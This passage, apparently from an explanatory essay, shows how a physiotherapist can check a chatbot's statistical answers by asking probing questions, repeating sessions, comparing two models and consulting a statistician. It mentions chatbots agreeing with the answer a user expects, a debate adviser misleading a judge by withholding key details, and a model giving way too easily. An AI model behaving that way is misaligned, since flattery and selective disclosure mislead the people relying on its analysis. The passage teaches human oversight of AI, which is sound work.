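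One of her questions concerns 20 patients who rated their pain out of 10 before and after treatment. The ratings fell by 1.2 points on average. The individual falls had a standard deviation (a measure of how much they varied) of 2.0, and the ratings before and after treatment each had a standard deviation of 2.2. Because the same patients gave both ratings, the right method uses each patient's own change. The standard error, which is roughly how far chance moves the average, is then

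2.0 / √20 ≈ 0.45

The fall is about 2.7 times this. If pain had not really changed on average, chance would produce a change that large less than 2% of the time.

A careless analysis would treat the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people. The standard error would then be

√(2.2²/20 + 2.2²/20) ≈ 0.70

The same fall is only 1.7 times this standard error, a result that chance would produce about 9% of the time. The chatbot might therefore conclude that there is no clear evidence of improvement, which sounds sensible and cautious. If the physiotherapist asks which standard error it used and it answers 0.70, she can spot the mistake by working out in her head that 2 divided by about 4.5 is less than 0.5. If she uses a calculator, she is no longer relying on conversation alone.

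The debate experiments offer some indirect support for this step. When a single adviser misled a judge in Khan and colleagues' study, the most common reason was that the judge had failed to draw out the key quotations. An adviser rarely volunteers the detail that would defeat its argument, so the judge has to ask for it.

Her checks may also go wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often each round of checking passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Suppose each of her checks, done correctly, would pass a wrong answer 30% of the time, and she does 10% of them so badly that any answer passes. A wrong answer then passes one check 37% of the time and three independent checks about 5% of the time. But if the 10% is instead the chance that a single misunderstanding of statistics spoils all her checks, a wrong answer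 passes three of them 12% of the time, and further checks can't bring this below 10%.

She then asks each question twice more in new sessions, with any memory feature switched off. She changes the wording and never reveals the answer she expects, since a chatbot may agree with her. She scores only the first answer, so that she can't pick the best of the three. Repetition exposes an unreliable model much better than a consistently wrong one. A model that makes a particular mistake 30% of the time will give inconsistent answers across the three sessions about 63% of the time. A model that has learnt the mistake and makes it 98% of the time will do so only about 6% of the time.

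A colleague puts the same questions to a second model and gives the judge both sets of answers, labelled A and B, with headings and bold type removed. Her marks will reveal a difference between the models only if it is large, but their disagreements are still useful. If A and B reach incompatible conclusions, the colleague can show each model the other's answer and ask for objections. This resembles the debates in the experiments, except that nobody has assigned the models sides, so one may give in too easily. If an objection changes the judge's mind, she should let the other model reply before she decides.

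She sends a statistician the two answers about patients who gave up treatment, without saying what she thinks of them. She chose these questions before the conversation because sending only the answers she found least convincing would have relied on her ability to spot errors in a subject she doesn't know.

The statistician's marks are her only evidence about answers she doesn't know enough to judge herself. Two answers are too few to establish how often the chatbot is right, since a chatbot that is right half the time has a 1 in 4 chance of getting both right. But they can reveal a serious fault, such as leaving out every patient who stopped coming. If many of those patients stopped because the treatment wasn't working, the clinic's results will look better than they are, and she has good reason not to let the chatbot analyse her records unsupervised.
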